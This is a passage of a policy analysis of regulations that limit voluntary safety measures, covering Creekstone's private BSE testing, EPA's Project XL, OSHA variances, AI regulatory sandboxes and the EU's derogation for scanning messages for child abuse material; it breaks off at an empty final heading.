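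The D.C. Circuit reversed the ruling on the kits on 29 August 2008, by two votes to one. Henderson (2008), in *Creekstone Farms Premium Beef, L.L.C. v. Department of Agriculture*, reasoned that a product needs to serve only one of the purposes in USDA's definition, and that the kit diagnoses BSE. It also helps to manage the disease, because a positive result lets officials destroy the carcass, trace the infection and check whether controls on cattle feed are working. Henderson read USDA's 2005 statement as applying only to blanket testing, not to tests on high-risk cattle. Creekstone had proposed blanket testing, so the ruling let USDA forbid that use of the kit because the kit was useful for testing high-risk cattle.

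Not every judge who sided with USDA relied on a general power over how firms use veterinary products. Judge Henderson found that power in a phrase Congress added in 1985, which allows regulations "otherwise to carry out" the Act. Judge Rogers agreed with the result on the narrower ground that USDA could attach conditions to the import permit because Bio-Rad made its kits in France. The court might have divided differently if the kits had been made in America.

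Chief Judge Sentelle dissented. He did not think that a test kit resembles a serum or that diagnosing an untreatable disease counts as treating it.

The appeals court decided that USDA had the power to refuse Creekstone, but not whether it had used that power reasonably. Neither side had yet asked for judgment on the claim that the refusal was arbitrary, so that claim went back to the district court. The Agricultural Policy Analysis Center's *Creekstone BSE case*, a column written soon after the ruling, listed the claim as one of two things to watch. The claim seems never to have led to a published decision.

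### How little the test would have found

USDA's best reason for refusing was that the rapid test was unlikely to detect infection in cattle as young as most of those slaughtered. The test works only when prions have reached a high concentration in the brain, which happens two or three months before the animal shows symptoms. Symptoms appear two to eight years after infection, five on average, but most American cattle are slaughtered before they are two.

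Later research supports the department. *Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy* (Kumagai, Daikai and Onodera, 2019) describes experiments in which researchers fed calves brain tissue from infected cattle. In calves that ate one gram, prions first became detectable in the brain 44 months later. Even in those that ate 100 grams, it took 30 months.

Suppose that one in 100,000 of Creekstone's cattle is infected, or three a year. This is probably too high, since USDA had found two cases in tests of about 750,000 high-risk cattle. If p is the share of cattle infected and s is the share of infections that the test catches, the chance that an animal with a negative result is infected is very nearly p × (1 − s).

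| Share of infections the test catches (invented) | Infected animals found | Chance that an animal with a negative result is infected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No test | None | 10 in a million |
| 1% | One every 33 years | 9.9 in a million |
| 10% | One every 3 years | 9 in a million |
| 90% | Nearly three a year | 1 in a million |

The test may well detect fewer than 1% of infected cattle under two years old. At 1%, Creekstone would spend about $200 million for each infected animal it found, and the testing would make buyers of its beef almost no safer. The test is far more informative in cattle that are about to fall ill or already look sick, and the USDA used it mainly on those.

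False positives would far outnumber real cases. If one healthy animal in 100,000 wrongly tested positive, Creekstone would have three false alarms a year, or about 100 for every infected animal it found. Checking a doubtful result with a slower laboratory method takes up to a week, and buyers might not wait. USDA warned of "devastating" effects on trade. According to the Congressional Research Service report, two inconclusive results in the department's own programme had already hurt cattle markets. Robertson found this concern more serious than the one about missed infections, but observed that USDA itself used the same Bio-Rad kits.

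Some evidence supported Creekstone. Routine testing in Europe had found infected cattle that looked healthy, and a few animals under 30 months old had tested positive in Europe and Japan. So testing young cattle has some chance of detecting an infection. But European countries tested healthy cattle only from the age of 24 or 30 months, and most American cattle are slaughtered before then.

Governments abroad have since moved towards USDA's position. Japan stopped requiring tests on its youngest cattle, and in 2013 the EU let member states stop testing healthy animals at slaughter. *Possible alignment of the EU BSE surveillance with the new WOAH provisions* (Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) recommends limiting systematic testing to cattle over five or six years old that die on the farm or, optionally, go to emergency slaughter. It attributes consumer protection mainly to the ban on feeding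 animal remains to livestock and to the removal of high-risk tissue, such as brain and spinal cord, from food. American packers already had to remove that tissue. Creekstone would have continued to do so, and its plan would have passed an equivalence test because it added a check without removing any.

### Whether a "tested" label misleads buyers

USDA said in April 2004 that Creekstone's testing would have "implied a consumer safety aspect that is not scientifically warranted", as Viña recorded. A true "tested for BSE" label could still mislead shoppers, who would probably think the beef safer than untested beef when the difference was negligible. The label would also cast doubt on untested beef. In *Court says no to private testing for mad cow*, Nestle (2008) mocked the objection that tested beef would make other meat seem unsafe and force other companies to test as well.

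The objection that testing would hurt rival packers depends on the objection that it would mislead shoppers. If testing made beef much safer, a packer that didn't test would lose sales to a better product. It has a fair complaint only if the label convinces shoppers of a difference that doesn't exist.

Creekstone replied that its customers wanted the test and that it would pay for the testing. Its plan also required nothing of other packers. In a Japanese poll from December 2005, over three-quarters of respondents were unwilling to eat American beef, and more than half thought their government should demand tests on all cattle slaughtered for export to Japan. Creekstone also pointed out that USDA grades meat and certifies it as organic without claiming that either makes it safer. But shoppers are much more likely to read a safety promise into a test for a fatal disease than into a grade,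 which weakens the comparison. Sentelle gave a better answer, at least for exports, when he said that Creekstone only wanted to assure foreign buyers that its beef was as well tested as their own.

USDA could have addressed the risk of deception without banning the test, either by allowing it only for exports or by requiring sellers to disclose on the label how rarely it detects BSE in young cattle. Robertson thought the consumer questions were a matter for the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, or perhaps the Commerce Department. By controlling the kits, USDA also avoided having to defend a restriction on what Creekstone could tell its customers. When Wild Oats Markets, a natural-food retailer, argued that the ban violated free speech, Robertson rejected the argument because the department had restricted only the sale of kits.

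### Caution, or protection for larger packers

Larger packers had a commercial interest in the refusal. AP reported that they feared having to pay for tests too if Creekstone tested its beef and advertised it as safe. American packers slaughter more than 30 million cattle a year, so testing them all at Creekstone's $20 an animal would cost more than $600 million. (The 40,000 cattle that USDA planned to test each year are closer to 0.1% of national slaughter than to the 1% given in the appeals court's opinion.) The Cattle Site's *Legal Fight Over Private BSE Testing Drags On* (2007) reports that the large packers had other arguments too. Not all of the industry agreed. Dodson's *Appeals Court Prevents Company From Testing for Mad Cow Disease*, written on behalf of R-CALF USA, a cattle producers' group, reports that the group was disappointed when Creekstone lost.

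Neither court found that USDA had acted to help the large packers, but the reason USDA gave in its June 2004 letter is consistent with that explanation as well as the scientific one. USDA cited a duty to "maintain domestic and international confidence in U.S. cattle and beef products". A false alarm would damage that confidence, and so would a label that made everyone else's beef look risky. USDA promotes American agriculture as well as controlling animal disease, so its officials may not have separated the two concerns themselves.

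The department's other decisions are just as hard to interpret. It was consistent in also refusing to require tests on Japanese beef, but conceding that such tests mattered would have strengthened Japan's case for demanding them on American beef.

USDA's response to Creekstone's offers is better evidence of why it refused. The firm had offered to hold each carcass until the result came back, limit who could see the results, share them with USDA and follow any reasonable protocol the department approved. Those terms would have addressed much of the worry about false alarms, and supervision by the university would have addressed more of it. A regulator concerned only about accuracy would probably have tried some version of the plan, but according to Creekstone, USDA never suggested one. USDA may still have feared that a single leaked result would cause a panic, or that it could not refuse the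 next packer once it had approved the first. To answer the claim that its refusal was arbitrary, it would have had to defend those choices in court.

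## Exemptions in exchange for better performance: Project XL, workplace variances and AI sandboxes

Other US regulators have invited any firm to apply for an exemption on terms they announced beforehand, whereas Creekstone had no application form and no published test to meet. The most ambitious scheme was Project XL, short for "excellence and leadership", which the Clinton administration launched in March 1995. In its call for proposals, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered to replace or modify specific rules for a limited number of applicants if they produced greater environmental benefits (EPA, 1995). The staff's motto was "If it isn't illegal, it isn't XL", according to *Regulatory Reinvention and Project XL* (Steinzor, 1996).

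The steady-burning rule forbade the lamp that Groendyke thought safer. Under Project XL, by contrast, a firm could offer an improvement that was already legal and ask in return for relief from a rule about something else. The programme is therefore a poor example of law preventing safer practices, but a good test of whether a regulator can get more protection than the law requires by offering exemptions.

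### Merck's agreement at Stonewall

The drug company Merck runs the Stonewall plant near Elkton, Virginia, about two kilometres from Shenandoah National Park, where air pollution had already damaged visibility, streams and vegetation. Merck's air permits required state approval before most changes to its manufacturing processes, and waiting for approval could delay a new drug. In August 1995, Merck proposed to make such changes without seeking approval each time.

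In return, Merck would replace its coal-fired boilers with gas-fired ones for about $10 million, a change that no regulation required, according to EPA's *Project XL Progress Report* (1999). It also accepted a cap of 1,202 tons on the whole site's yearly emissions of the main air pollutants, 20% below the 1992–93 average of 1,503 tons. Within that total, sulphur dioxide had a cap of 539 tons (25% below its earlier average) and nitrogen oxides one of 262 tons (10% below). The cap on fine particles was about equal to earlier emissions. As long as Merck stayed under the caps, it could alter its production lines as it liked.

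Monitoring became stricter as emissions rose. Merck reported once a year when emissions were below 75% of the total cap, or about 900 tons. It reported twice a year between 75% and 90%, and every month above 90%, or about 1,080 tons. This gave Merck a reason to stay well under the cap.

Several legal documents implemented the deal. The most important was EPA's *Project XL Site-Specific Rulemaking for Merck & Co., Inc. Stonewall Plant* (1997), a federal regulation that applies to one factory. It replaced most of the ordinary permit rules for new sources of pollution and swapped some hazardous-waste air rules for conditions in the new permit. Virginia granted a variance from its own rules and issued the permit, which took effect in February 1998 and has no expiry date.

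Merck finished converting the boilers in July 2000 and began operating under the caps that November, more than five years after it applied. Merck's *Annual Progress Report* (2001) lists total emissions of 569 tons for 2000, less than half the cap, even though the plant burned coal for part of the year. The new boilers emitted 22 tons from May to December, and Merck calculated that coal would have produced 483. These are Merck's own figures, but there is little reason to doubt the reduction, since it is what one would expect from replacing coal with gas.

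The cap is easier to criticise. An environmental group asked why it fell by only 20% when the new boilers would cut emissions by 60%. EPA replied that actual emissions would drop to about 600 tons, leaving Merck room to emit another 600 as it grew, and that without this room Merck would have had no reason to take part or to convert the boilers. EPA was betting that Merck would not use all of that room.

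Merck could also change the mix of pollutants it emitted. Volatile organic compounds, which help to form ozone and come mainly from solvents at this plant, had no cap of their own and could rise by about 650 tons from a starting level of 408. EPA argued that ozone around Stonewall depends on nitrogen oxides, which the deal did cap, and that the worst case would add less than 0.5 parts per billion of ozone, against a standard of 80. This argument is persuasive for ozone, but solvent vapours can harm people in other ways, so the permit requires Merck to model concentrations at its boundary once these emissions pass 510 tons.

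Local residents and the National Park Service had some influence on the terms. EPA told commenters that Merck at first agreed to cap emissions at the 1992–93 level, and that the 20% cut came out of talks with a group that included both.

The Virginia Administrative Code's *Variance for Merck Stonewall Plant* (1997) was still in force in July 2026. Later amendments to the state rules it covers apply to the plant only if the state's air board specifically extends them to it. Steinzor had recommended that such agreements normally bind regulators for only five years, so that a firm would not escape new rules that its competitors had to follow. Merck's agreement instead provides for a meeting with local stakeholders every five years, which is a much weaker check.

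### Better than what?

EPA wanted performance "superior" to what a firm would achieve by complying with current and reasonably anticipated rules, but it did not at first set a baseline for measuring the improvement. Steinzor identified three baselines that firms might choose: the plant's actual emissions, the emissions its permits allowed, or the emissions it expected after expanding.

The choice mattered little to Merck but a great deal to 3M, a manufacturer that wanted a similar cap for its factory in Hutchinson, Minnesota. Marcus, Geffen and Sexton give the figures for volatile organic compounds, the factory's main pollutant, in *Advising, Monitoring, and Evaluating a Minnesota Pollution Control Agency Pilot Project*. The table compares the two plants, in tons a year.

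| Plant | Permitted emissions | Actual emissions | Proposed cap | Cap compared with permitted | Cap compared with actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merck (main air pollutants) | 2,700 | 1,503 | 1,202 | 55% lower | 20% lower |
| 3M (volatile organic compounds) | 33,989 | 2,307 | 4,500 | 87% lower | 95% higher |

3M offered a far larger cut from its permitted emissions than Merck did, but it was asking for permission to emit nearly twice as much as it actually did.

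The 3M figures also show why permitted emissions make a poor baseline. The factory was emitting about 7% of what its permits allowed, so a regulator could require a huge cut in permitted emissions and still end up with dirtier air. Expected growth does not justify the proposed cap of 4,500 tons either. 3M expected production to rise by nearly 70%, which would mean about 3,900 tons at 1995 rates of pollution. The cap would therefore have let it pollute about 15% more per unit of output than in 1995. 3M might have stayed well below the cap, but the cap did not require it to.

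Using actual emissions as the baseline has a different fault, because it penalises firms that cut their emissions early. 3M had cut its emissions by 87% since 1987, which implies that the factory emitted about 17,700 tons in that year. If 3M had applied then, a cap of 4,500 tons would have counted as a 75% reduction. Merck applied before it replaced its boilers. If it had replaced them first, its actual emissions would have been about 600 tons, and the cap that EPA accepted would have counted as a doubling. A firm that expects such a programme therefore gains most by postponing its improvements until it can trade them for exemptions.

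With 3M, EPA tried a more demanding comparison. It wanted the company to estimate each year what the factory would have emitted under the ordinary rules, and to emit less than that, perhaps at least 10% less. Papers for EPA's July 1996 team meeting call this the "actuals to actuals test" and list as an unsolved problem how to calculate emissions under rules the plant was no longer following. This is the right comparison in principle because it isolates the effect of the exemption, but it depends on guesses about which permits 3M would have sought and what controls regulators would have imposed, and the two sides could have argued about those every year.

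Among other tests, Steinzor suggested requiring each plant to emit no more than it would with the relevant control technology. This benchmark doesn't depend on the firm's past conduct, so it doesn't reward delay or give credit for an old, lax permit. But it brings back some of the prescriptive judgement about equipment that Project XL was supposed to replace.

The baseline also affects the programme's reported success. EPA credited three companies' projects with eliminating 20,853 tons of the main air pollutants in 1997 and 1998. It calculated this by subtracting actual emissions from each project's baseline. If a baseline was higher than the plant's real emissions before the project, the total includes tons that the plant had never emitted.

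### Why the programme stayed small

EPA had pledged to start 50 pilot projects within two years. By October 1999, more than four years later, 15 were running and 35 were in development. The agency had also promised to reach final agreements within six months of accepting a proposal, but the early agreements took more than a year.

One obstacle was that Congress had not given EPA a general power to waive environmental statutes, so the agency's enforcement staff at first offered not to prosecute firms for breaches that an agreement allowed. The firms still risked lawsuits, because US environmental laws let private citizens sue polluters directly.

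Under Project XL, EPA issued regulations that applied to a single site. In Merck's case, it claimed the right to adopt, for one plant, any interpretation a statute could support, even one that contradicted its own long-standing practice. This let EPA change its own rules for a site, but not the statutes behind them. When 3M wanted a ten-year cap, EPA said the Clean Air Act allowed only a five-year permit. Marcus and colleagues concluded that Congress should pass a statute to authorise such experiments.

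Steinzor thought the real trouble was EPA's approach rather than the missing statute. EPA was presenting each deal as a model for whole industries without setting a firm standard for approving it, which gave environmental groups every reason to fight the deals. The 3M negotiations suggest that the missing statute and EPA's approach were both part of the problem. A statute could have allowed a ten-year permit and blocked citizens' suits, but the parties would still have disagreed about whether 4,500 tons was an improvement on 2,307.

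Negotiation was also expensive. *The Cost of Developing Site-Specific Environmental Regulations* (Blackman and Mazurek, 1999) surveyed participants in 11 projects and found that an agreement cost more than $450,000 on average. The paper calls this the cost "per firm", but *The Economics of Tailored Regulation and the Implications for Project XL* (Krupnick, Boyd and colleagues) assigns $350,000 to the facility and $110,000 to EPA's regional office. Neither figure seems to include the time of staff at EPA's headquarters. About half the cost came from dealing with the regional offices and getting final approval from headquarters. Only about a fifth came from talks with local stakeholders, which many people had blamed for the expense.

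The most inventive proposals cost the most. Every project in the more expensive half of the sample either covered several facilities or, like Merck's, exchanged individual air permits for a cap, while nobody in the cheaper half asked for a cap. The sample has only 11 projects, so each half contains just five or six, but the pattern is awkward for a programme whose purpose was to test new ideas. A company about to spend $10 million on boilers can tolerate a cost of $350,000. Small firms could rarely justify it, and almost all the participants were large.

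Krupnick and colleagues also used an economic model to study how exemptions affect competitors. An exemption lowers a firm's costs, so the firm can take customers from a rival that has no exemption but may be more efficient. Extending the exemption to everyone removes this advantage, but it also leaves firms with little reason to pay for the first negotiation. Grote and the tank truck association, for example, built on Groendyke's lamps without having paid for that negotiation. The researchers found little evidence on whether Project XL had actually harmed competitors, partly because so few projects were running.

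Disagreement over the baseline was one of several reasons the 3M project collapsed in 1996. EPA also wanted stronger enforcement, including a quick return to the ordinary rules if the company exceeded its caps. The environmental group NRDC (1996) objected that the factory could emit more volatile organic compounds than all but the 70 most polluting facilities in the country. Marcus and colleagues, who took part in the negotiations, blamed unclear goals, poor coordination and too little trust.

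EPA's *Regulatory Reinvention (XL) Pilot Projects* (1997) then clarified what the agency meant by superior performance. The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency, which had backed 3M, complained that the new guidance greatly limited the programme's original intent, which was to set standards above existing regulation and let companies decide how to meet them. That is a fair description of how the programme began, but 3M's factory had outperformed its permits years earlier, so it would already have met a standard set above them.

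In *EPA's Project XL* (1996), Ginsberg and Cummis, a private lawyer and an EPA policy adviser, considered existing regulation overly prescriptive and Project XL a promising model for reform. Merck's case partly supports their view, because a conventional permit would not have made the company replace its boilers. Steinzor did not object to tailored plans, but called the programme as EPA ran it a "regulatory free-for-all". The paper company Weyerhaeuser attached a ten-page list of exemptions to its draft agreement, one of which would have eliminated the plant's spill-control plan. HADCO, a manufacturer that wanted relief from a hazardous-waste rule, stated in its proposal that it had not sought anyone's support. Steinzor was writing about drafts, and conceded that regulators might strike out the worst requests.

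In its account of what it learned, EPA reported that its national rules for drug factories, issued in September 1998, drew on the Merck agreement by approving some production changes in advance. Merck did not start operating under its caps until November 2000, so EPA had borrowed negotiated terms before there were any results from them. A year before it issued the rules, EPA had written that it would be premature to spread such ideas before finding out whether they worked.

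### Variances for safer workplaces

OSHA's variances have a firmer legal basis, because Congress authorised them in the Occupational Safety and Health Act. OSHA (2025) lists temporary, experimental, permanent and national-defence variances. An employer with a better method would apply for a permanent variance under section 6(d) of the Act. It must show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that its workplace will be as safe and healthful as under the standard. It must also tell its workers about the application, and they can take part in a hearing.

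The test for a variance is less demanding than Project XL's, since the employer need only match the standard. But it leaves much less to argue about, because the baseline is full compliance, whatever the employer did before, and the comparison covers the same hazards to the same workers. A tunnelling contractor can't offer cleaner air in the site office in exchange for faster decompression. Where the standard is as outdated as the decompression tables, matching it is little evidence of safety, and workers are protected mainly by the conditions that OSHA attaches.

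OSHA grants few variances. Its notices record at least three permanent ones from 2023 through 2025, all for tunnelling in compressed air. The Traylor-Shea joint venture received one in March 2023, according to OSHA's list, and two more contractors received theirs on 29 December 2025. In May 2026 OSHA gave another tunnelling venture, Obayashi-Jay Dee, an interim order while it considered the application. A longer OSHA list has 26 entries after March 2015, including applications and interim orders as well as grants. States that run their own workplace programmes also issue their own variances, so the national total is higher.

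The procedure can also be too slow for an interim order to be much help. According to OSHA, the builders of the Potomac River tunnel applied on 1 April 2024 and waited almost 16 months for an interim order and about 21 months for the variance.

In April 2014, OSHA adopted a uniform variance for builders of tall chimneys and revoked older ones, which let it handle repeated requests more quickly. It added two more companies that July. The standard itself did not change, but a new applicant could join on the established terms without having to justify them again in full.

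Alternatively, an employer can adopt the better method and rely on OSHA's policy on minimal, or "de minimis", violations. Section 9 of the Act lets the agency issue a notice instead of a citation when a violation has no direct or immediate relationship to safety or health. OSHA applies this to state-of-the-art methods that protect workers at least as well as the rule does. This goes beyond the literal wording, which describes trivial matters, because a contractor's decompression method is not trivial. But OSHA's reading makes sense if violations are judged by their effect on workers, since these methods leave workers no less safe.

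The test is therefore close to that of section 6(d), but neither workers nor the public can comment. If the inspector disagrees and issues a citation, the employer can still argue before an independent review commission that the breach was minimal. OSHA publishes every variance in the Federal Register but no comparable notice of minimal breaches, so the short list of variances is weak evidence of how often employers depart from standards for good reasons. The policy is better suited to cheap changes that the employer can easily reverse than to projects such as tunnels, which are expensive and hard to undo.

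### AI sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a regulator relaxes a rule, or promises not to punish certain breaches, while a firm tests a new product. Several governments have set up or proposed sandboxes for AI. Regulators invite applications and attach conditions, as they did in Project XL, but they seldom require better performance in return.

Utah runs an AI sandbox. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, a company signs an agreement with the state's AI office and the agency that already regulates its field, and the agreement can adjust how one specific rule applies during the test. By January 2026, the state had signed these "regulatory mitigation agreements" with three companies, according to National Law Review: ElizaChat, whose app schools can offer to teenagers for their mental health; Dentacor, which helps diagnose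 dental conditions; and Doctronic, which uses AI to handle prescription refills.

Utah's agreement with ElizaChat, for example, requires the company to have a protocol for passing severe cases to a trusted adult. If the app holds conversations that would require a therapist's licence, the company has 30 days to fix the problem, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat* (2024). These safeguards are meant to contain the risks of a new product, and ElizaChat does not have to show that teenagers will be safer with the app than with a licensed therapist.

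That may be the wrong comparison, since many teenagers have no therapist. Doctronic raises the same baseline problem. Its refills might look worse than a careful doctor's but much better than leaving a patient without pills because they can't get an appointment. A sandbox could help by collecting data on what patients do when the service is not available, since an agreement that records only the product's own errors will not settle the question.

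According to the Better Utah Institute, Utah amended the law in 2026 to add "joint interpretation agreements", in which a company, the AI office and the relevant agencies formally clarify how existing law applies to a technology. Such an agreement resembles a comfort letter signed by several parties, and it could be more useful than a waiver to a firm that wants to take a stricter precaution but is unsure whether the law allows it. No agreement with Utah can excuse a company from federal law.

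The federal proposal, the SANDBOX Act that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, is much broader. It would let AI developers ask the White House science office to waive or modify federal regulations so that they could test products or offer them temporarily (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025, *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations*). Some decisions would be due within 90 days, and waivers could last up to ten years in total (LegisLetter, 2025, *S. 2750*). By May 2026 the bill had been referred to committee but had not advanced further.

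The bill would create the explicit waiver power that EPA lacked, but it sets no standard of superior performance. Applicants would have to explain how they would limit risks to health, safety and consumers, but they would not have to reduce those risks below the level that the waived rule achieves. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* presents the bill as a light-touch way to make safe deployment easier. Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, places it in a broader movement to remove constraints on AI. A company could use a waiver to adopt a stricter practice, but nothing in the scheme would favour it over a company that simply wanted fewer rules. The 90-day deadline also looks optimistic, because under Project XL EPA couldn't meet a six-month target even for rules it had written itself.

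The European Union's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* requires each member state to have at least one AI sandbox working by 2 August 2027. The original deadline was a year earlier, but EU governments approved a delay in June 2026. In August 2025, only Spain had a sandbox running and 16 countries had announced no plans for one, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). The EU's AI Office is due to run a further sandbox from 2028, CMS reports.

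Article 57 gives participants less freedom than the American schemes do. The AI Act still applies to them, and the authorities supervise the test, help them comply, and can halt the test if they find a serious risk that nobody can reduce. A firm that keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot receive an administrative fine for breaching the Act, but it remains liable for any damage it causes. That protection would help a company that is unsure how the Act applies to a new safeguard, but not one whose safeguard is a crime under national law, because it does not prevent prosecution.

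## Voluntary scanning of messages for child abuse material in the EU

For years, email and messaging companies have searched their users' messages for images of child sexual abuse, although no EU law requires them to. Since December 2020 they have needed a derogation (an exemption) from EU privacy law to do so. The EU created the derogation seven months late, extended it once, let it lapse in April 2026 and restored it in July. Unlike Creekstone, which wanted to test its own cattle, and Groendyke, which put lamps on its own trailers, a company that scans messages intrudes on the privacy of users it has no reason to suspect.

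### How a telecoms reform removed the legal basis

The main method is hash-matching. A child protection organisation keeps a database of images that people have confirmed as abuse, with a hash for each one. A hash is a digital signature that cannot be turned back into the picture. The company's software computes the hash of each image a user sends and checks it against those in the database. Some companies also use AI classifiers to detect abuse images that are not yet in any database, or text patterns that suggest grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes.

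Until 20 December 2020, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was the only EU law governing voluntary scanning of webmail and messaging apps for child abuse material. The next day, a new telecoms code brought these services under the stricter ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which protects the confidentiality of communications and makes no provision for voluntary searches. From then on, companies could not rely on the GDPR alone, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026), which contains the text of the current derogation. National parliaments could have legislated exceptions, but not all did.

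The legislators wanted to put messaging under the same privacy rules as other communications services, and the loss of scanning was a side effect. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, anticipated the problem and published a proposed exemption on 10 September 2020. The exemption did not take effect until 2 August 2021, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Applicability of the derogation from ePrivacy Directive*.

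In the meantime Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU, while Google, Microsoft and a few others carried on. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house that receives the companies' reports, counted 58% fewer reports relating to the EU over the first 18 weeks. That is a large fall for one company's decision to cause, but several reports can concern the same image, so the figure does not measure how many children or offenders the police failed to find.

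Regulation 2021/1232 fixed this by letting companies depart from two articles of the directive in order to find, report and remove child abuse material. Those articles protect the confidentiality of messages and of traffic data (who wrote to whom, and when). The regulation did not require companies to scan or give them a legal ground for scanning under the GDPR, so they still had to find one themselves.

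The regulation was temporary, with an original expiry date of 3 August 2024, because the EU expected to replace it with a permanent law, which the Commission proposed in May 2022. Because the permanent law was not close to adoption, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) called for an extension, and the legislators moved the date to 3 April 2026. Parliament was ready to negotiate the permanent law in November 2023, but the Council, which represents the member states' governments, did not agree on its position until November 2025.

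### The lapse in April 2026

In December 2025 the Commission asked for another two years, but this time Parliament wanted different terms. On 11 March 2026 it voted by 458 to 103, with 63 abstentions, for an extension only to August 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*. Under its terms, companies could have searched only for images already identified as abuse or flagged by a user or a recognised organisation. They would have had to limit searches to people whom a judicial authority reasonably suspected, and could not have scanned encrypted messages. Birgit Sippel, the rapporteur (the member who steers a proposal through Parliament), said these limits would produce a framework that could "withstand judicial scrutiny".

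The Council wanted the old terms unchanged. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026) reported that talks broke down on 16 March. Ten days later Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to the European Parliament. The derogation therefore expired after 3 April, which made all scanning for child abuse material unlawful on the services the directive covers, although most members had voted for some scanning and the governments wanted more.

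Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap responded with a joint statement, which Microsoft's *Reaffirming our commitment to child safety* (2026) dates to 3 April, the last day of legal cover. The four companies called the outcome an "irresponsible failure" and promised to "continue to take voluntary action on our relevant Interpersonal Communication Services". The statement does not explicitly promise to scan private messages, but it is hard to read it any other way. Facebook, which Meta owns, had stopped scanning in 2020. Meta may have changed course because the companies that kept scanning then came to no obvious harm.

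The companies could also point to a conflicting duty, though the conflict is milder than it sounds. IWF's *‘Irresponsible failure’*, a news report on the website of the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and catalogues abuse images, described scanning as now illegal while companies remained liable for removing illegal content under the Digital Services Act. A company generally becomes liable under that Act once it knows about the content, so the Act does not by itself require companies to search for it.

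No authority seems to have taken public action against any of the four companies during the lapse, which lasted nearly 17 weeks. Few privacy regulators would want to bring a test case against a company for looking for child abuse images. But at most, regulators were choosing not to enforce the rules, so a user could still have complained or sued.

### How the derogation came back

In mid-June Roberta Metsola, Parliament's president, urged EU leaders at a summit to try again, according to Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*. Critics objected that, after the March vote, her job was to convey Parliament's rejection. On 2 July the Council adopted a text that repeated the lapsed regulation and sent it to Parliament for a second reading.

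The procedure mattered a great deal because a majority of the votes cast is enough at first reading, but at second reading the Council's text stands unless an absolute majority of all members, then 360, votes to reject or amend it. A member who stays away therefore has the same effect as one who votes for the Council's text. The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* gives the votes to reject the text. *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, gives the votes on the failed amendments. HowTheyVote.eu's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* gives the vote on urgency.

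| Date in 2026 | Question put to Parliament | For | Against | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 March | Extend to August 2027 on narrower terms | 458 | 103 | Adopted as Parliament's position |
| 26 March | Extend the derogation | 228 | 311 | Rejected |
| 7 July | Handle the Council's text urgently | 331 | 304 | Adopted |
| 9 July | Reject the Council's text | 314 | 276 | Failed, 46 votes short |
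| 9 July | Limit scanning to specific suspects | 322 | 255 | Failed, 38 short |
| 9 July | Forbid scanning for unknown images | 345 | 237 | Failed, 15 short |
| 9 July | Forbid scanning for grooming | 346 | 254 | Failed, 14 short |
| 9 July | Reject the text as amended | 276 | 286 | Failed |

Parliament voted to exclude encrypted messages, with 360 votes in favour. The Council accepted that change on 23 July, with Hungary voting against and Belgium abstaining, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026). The resulting Regulation 2026/1881 is dated 24 July and was published in the EU's Official Journal on 28 July, according to Europalov's *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet* (2026), a Norwegian record of EU legislation. It has applied since 31 July and expires on 3 April 2028.

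EDRi concludes that Parliament has no majority for mass scanning. That is true of the members who voted on 9 July, and it may well be true of the whole Parliament. In the first vote to reject the text, 112 members did not take part, and the rejection would have passed if 46 of them (41%) had voted for it. EDRi blames the absences on the timing of the vote, in the last session before the summer break, but some members may have stayed away on purpose, knowing that this would make rejection less likely.

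### What companies may now do

The regulation covers webmail, messaging and similar services, but not audio communications. It applies only to users' communications, so it does not help a company that wants to test whether its AI model can produce abuse images.

Companies may look for known and new images of child abuse, and for grooming. Their technology must be state of the art and intrude on privacy as little as possible. Software that scans text may detect patterns that suggest abuse but must not be able to work out what a message is about. Software that looks for grooming must rely on objective risk factors, such as an age gap between the two people. It is not obvious how a program could spot grooming without, in some sense, working out what the conversation is about.

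Before using a technology, a company must assess its effect on data protection and consult the national data protection authority. It must also tell users that it is scanning, give them a way to complain, and delete data on suspected abuse within 12 months. A member of staff must confirm suspected new images and grooming before the company reports them to the police or to a child protection organisation. The regulation does not require this check for images already in a database, although Bluewin reports that it applies to all suspected cases.

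The derogation excludes any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the company carrying it cannot scan its contents. Some governments had hoped to use client-side scanning instead, in which software on the phone checks a picture before encrypting it. The words "will be" rule that out, and "has been" rules out checking the picture after it arrives. The old derogation had allowed client-side scanning, according to Bluewin, and France complained that the new wording was very broad.

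In practice the derogation covers services such as Gmail, Outlook and Instagram, but not WhatsApp or Signal. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo currently use it, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. Offenders who know the rules can switch to an encrypted app, so scanning will mostly catch people who don't know them or don't bother to switch.

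### What scanning finds, and what it gets wrong

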